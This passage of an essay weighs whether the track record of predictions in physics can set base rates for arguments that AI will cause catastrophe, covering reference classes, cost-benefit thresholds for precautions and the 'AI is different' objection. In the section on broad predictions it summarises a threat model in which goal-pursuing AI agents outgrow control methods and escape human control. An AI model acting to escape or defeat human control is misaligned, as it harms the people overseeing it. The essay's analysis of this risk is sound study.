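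Magnus and Callender call arguments about one kind of thing "retail" and arguments about science in general "wholesale". Physicists came to accept atoms for retail reasons, such as Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908. Argument and experiment also changed the mind of Max Planck, once a forceful opponent. Nobody argued that atoms must exist because most atomic theories turn out to be true. The evidence was so strong that a person's initial confidence hardly mattered. If evidence multiplies the odds by one million, a person who starts out 10% sure ends up more than 99.99% sure, and so does one who starts at 74%.

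dxu's own example is thermodynamics. The conservation of energy follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, by a theorem of the mathematician Emmy Noether. The rule that disorder increases follows from the very orderly state in which the universe began. Someone who understands this, dxu wrote, can no longer imagine a world like ours in which thermodynamics is false. A critic would have to find a flaw in the derivation or show that the laws of physics are different from what we think. dxu held that critics of Yudkowsky's theory should do the same kind of work, by identifying a specific way in which advanced AI would differ from what the theory assumes.

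Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed deep theories linking advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics, and a listener who accepted each one until somebody refuted it would believe them all. He agreed that expected utility is a useful way to think about AI, but thought Yudkowsky needed it to be much more fundamental than that and hadn't shown that it was.

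dxu is right that a list of failed theories doesn't refute a particular argument. But thermodynamics is a poor model for an argument that can do without a record, since it has made correct predictions for almost two centuries. Being unable to imagine an alternative is also weak evidence. In 1860 no astronomer could have imagined that curved space explained Mercury's orbit. Dawid, who wants to defend trust in untested theories, concedes that the data supporting a theory can't show that nobody has overlooked a rival, because the rival would fit the same data. That is why he needs the record of similar theories.

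The base rate also matters because an argument that looks airtight may contain a mistake. Suppose that a sound argument would guarantee the prediction, and that if the argument is unsound the prediction is as likely to be true as others of its kind:

chance the prediction is true = s + (1 − s) × base rate

Here s is the chance that the argument is sound. If s is 90%, the prediction has a 91% chance of being right with a base rate of 10% and a 97% chance with a base rate of 74%, so the record makes little difference. If s is 30%, the chances are 37% and 82%. A person who has checked every step may have good reason for a high s. An outsider has to estimate s partly from how often arguments that experts found compelling have turned out to be sound, which is another base rate.

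The philosopher Stathis Psillos defended the no-miracles argument with cases in which people can properly ignore base rates. Dyck examined these cases and found that they don't rescue the argument. Whether the case for AI risk does better depends on its details and can't be settled by a general rule about deep theories.

### When a small probability is enough

Another reply gives up the strong form and says that a modest probability justifies precautions, as Rabi told Fermi. In the simplest case, where a precaution would certainly work, it is worth taking if:

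probability of the disaster × the loss > cost of the precaution

If the loss is 50 times the cost of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 2%, whether the true figure is 10% or 74%. If the loss is only twice the cost, the probability has to exceed 50%, and correcting the base rate reverses the decision. Cheap precautions against AI are therefore still worth taking after the correction. The case for expensive ones, such as halting development, depends more on the probability, although people who expect everyone on earth to die reply that the loss outweighs almost any cost.

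The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high on average. David Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He is mainly criticising claims about the value of the distant future, but his objections also apply to AI. Anyone can invent more high-stakes scenarios, such as a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone. Most must have tiny probabilities, because the probabilities of scenarios that exclude one another can't add up to more than 100%. And if an argument repeats the move for five independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance, the chance that all five are true is one in ten billion.

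Chappell answered that Thorstad treated his own sense of what is implausible as the default and demanded extensive argument only from the other side. People insure their homes against fire without expecting one. Chappell had also made an exception for cases where opposite high-stakes possibilities cancel each other out.

Even if 10% of physicists' serious predictions come true, Thorstad's objection rules out assigning a 10% chance to every disaster somebody can describe. A writer on AI risk first has to show that the prediction follows from a serious theory. The theory could also be right without a disaster following, for example if governments stopped companies from building the dangerous kind of AI. But someone who gives reasons for a probability of a few per cent is doing what Thorstad asks for, and doesn't need the strong form of the argument from physics.

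### Which record applies to AI?

The argument from physics relies on how often theories of a certain kind have been right. In debates about AI, writers more often cite the rate of a certain kind of event, and they disagree widely about which events to count.

Freitas Groff (2023) compared several reference classes. One was the effect of humans on other species, measured for example by how much land people have taken over and how far wildlife populations have fallen. His estimates for this class alone range from less than one in ten billion to 50%. A weighted arithmetic mean gives about 6% and a weighted geometric mean gives 0.014%, so the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of more than 400.

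In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander shows how easily a writer can pick a reference class to suit a conclusion. He counts about a dozen times that one humanlike species gave rise to a more intelligent one, claims that the new species wiped out the old one each time, and gets a base rate of about 100%. The fossil record doesn't establish that claim, but his point is that trading base rates, which he calls "reference class tennis", settles nothing unless people argue for one class over another.

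Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as an ordinary technology and reject scenarios in which its abilities increase suddenly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". Narayanan and Kapoor's two positions are compatible, because the history of technology can help predict how fast businesses will adopt AI without helping to estimate the risk of extinction.

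The track record of predictions in physics may also be a poor guide to theories of AI. Le Verrier calculated a position from a law that astronomers had tested for more than a century, while the theories behind AI risk consist largely of verbal arguments about systems nobody has built. That suggests a lower success rate than in physics. But AI researchers can build and test successive generations of systems, while Le Verrier had no comparable way to check his reasoning by experiment. If their theories keep making correct predictions about each new generation before anyone tests it, AI theories will have a track record that can be used instead of the one from physics.

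That record would support predictions about the next generation better than predictions about an AI far beyond human abilities. Mendeleev predicted well for elements between known ones and badly for those beyond the end of his table, and an AI much smarter than any human is similarly outside the range of anything observed so far. A good record also supports only claims of the same kind as those it contains, as *What Naturalness Measures* argues about fine-tuning. There is therefore little reason to set the initial estimate of the success rate for predictions about the most advanced AI above the rate for physics, and some reason to set it lower.

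### Broad predictions and long arguments

Defenders can object that the prediction of a particle is very specific, while "AI will escape human control" covers many possible events. Broad predictions do come true more often, and the either-or claim about Mercury's drift was much safer than the prediction of Vulcan. A fair comparison would therefore use other broad predictions, but the tally of 61 contains hardly any.

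A broad outcome can still depend on a long argument. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* argues that many AIs will become agents that pursue goals; that those goals are hard to verify because developers grow AI systems instead of specifying them; that methods of controlling the systems will become less reliable as they grow more capable; and that superhuman agents with even slightly wrong goals could be catastrophic. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. At 95% each, it is 81%. The breadth of the outcome therefore doesn't make up for doubts about the steps, though these figures aren't estimates of the risk, because a disaster could also happen by another route.

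The prediction that everyone will die is also narrower than it sounds. It doesn't specify how people will die, but it excludes every future in which AI escapes control and anyone survives.

### "But AI is different"

In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) objects that people who warn of AI catastrophe have a way to dismiss any base rate. The essay gives three examples. When sceptics point out that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the reply is that AI will be more capable than slaves and have more alien goals. When sceptics say that humans and chimpanzees don't strictly optimise anything, the reply is that enough intelligence will find ways to do so. When sceptics note the physical limits on how fast AI can improve itself, the reply is that a smarter system will get round them.

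AgentMa calls the premise that AI is different "self-sealing", because a defender can give the unspecified future system whatever property the argument needs. AgentMa thinks this is why some well-informed people put the risk at 1% while others put it at 50%. AgentMa also argues that historians still can't agree on what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should do worse.

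The essay states that arguments of this form "have a poor forecasting record" but gives no count of them. Its main illustration is a passage by Dwarkesh Patel about one failure, chosen because readers know how it turned out. Patel describes how the factions before the Russian Revolution debated the future at length but missed what later mattered most to economic growth.

In a reply below the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, a commenter named Luci, presented as an autonomous AI agent, argues that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class takes as much justification as taking it out. This is correct, but it leaves both sides with only wide uncertainty.

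The best answer comes from a commenter, Vivek S., who accepts the history of technology as a guide to how AI will spread through the economy. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but he doesn't think this shows that AI can't, since AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so. On this view, "AI is different" is a good reply when someone names the difference and explains why it matters to the question, but not when they bring up the difference only after a critic has cited an awkward precedent.

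AgentMa's objection is most damaging to writers who use history selectively. Someone may reasonably hold that AI is too different from anything in physics for Vulcan and supersymmetry to be relevant, but that would also make Neptune and the positron irrelevant, and the argument from physics would have to be dropped.

### Predictions that AI will be safe

A low success rate for theory-driven predictions is a reason to be less confident in a theory of AI catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that AI will be safe. When astronomers gave up on Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, the orbit was still precessing faster than Newton's theory predicted. Similarly, if Yudkowsky's account of why AI is dangerous is wrong, AI may still be dangerous for a reason nobody has thought of.

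The same standard applies to confident predictions of safety, because they also concern something nobody has observed. If the claim that companies will be able to keep a superhuman AI under control rests on a theory, such as the idea that market pressure will produce reliable systems, it deserves no higher starting rate than the theories of catastrophe. Two rival theories could each start at 10%, leaving 80% for futures that neither describes.

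Counting the ways the future could go can't show that extinction is unlikely, because the result depends entirely on how one divides up the future. Some people argue that since the future is uncertain and extinction is only one of, say, 100 ways it could go, its chance is 1%. A pessimist could just as well list 99 ways to die and count survival as the remaining one. Alexander attributes roughly the first argument to the economist Tyler Cowen and rejects it.

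Past false alarms don't help either, for the reasons Alexander gave about the fear of coffee. On Astral Codex Ten, he also tests his own side with an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, shortly before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Rutherford's mistaken denial is only one case, so it is no better as a sample than a single false alarm.

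Aryeh Englander made a similar point in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If forecasts about AI are as unreliable as they say, he asked, how can they be confident of either claim? He agreed with them that governments should prefer policies that would help across a range of estimates of the risk. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI, since that conclusion would also need a forecast.
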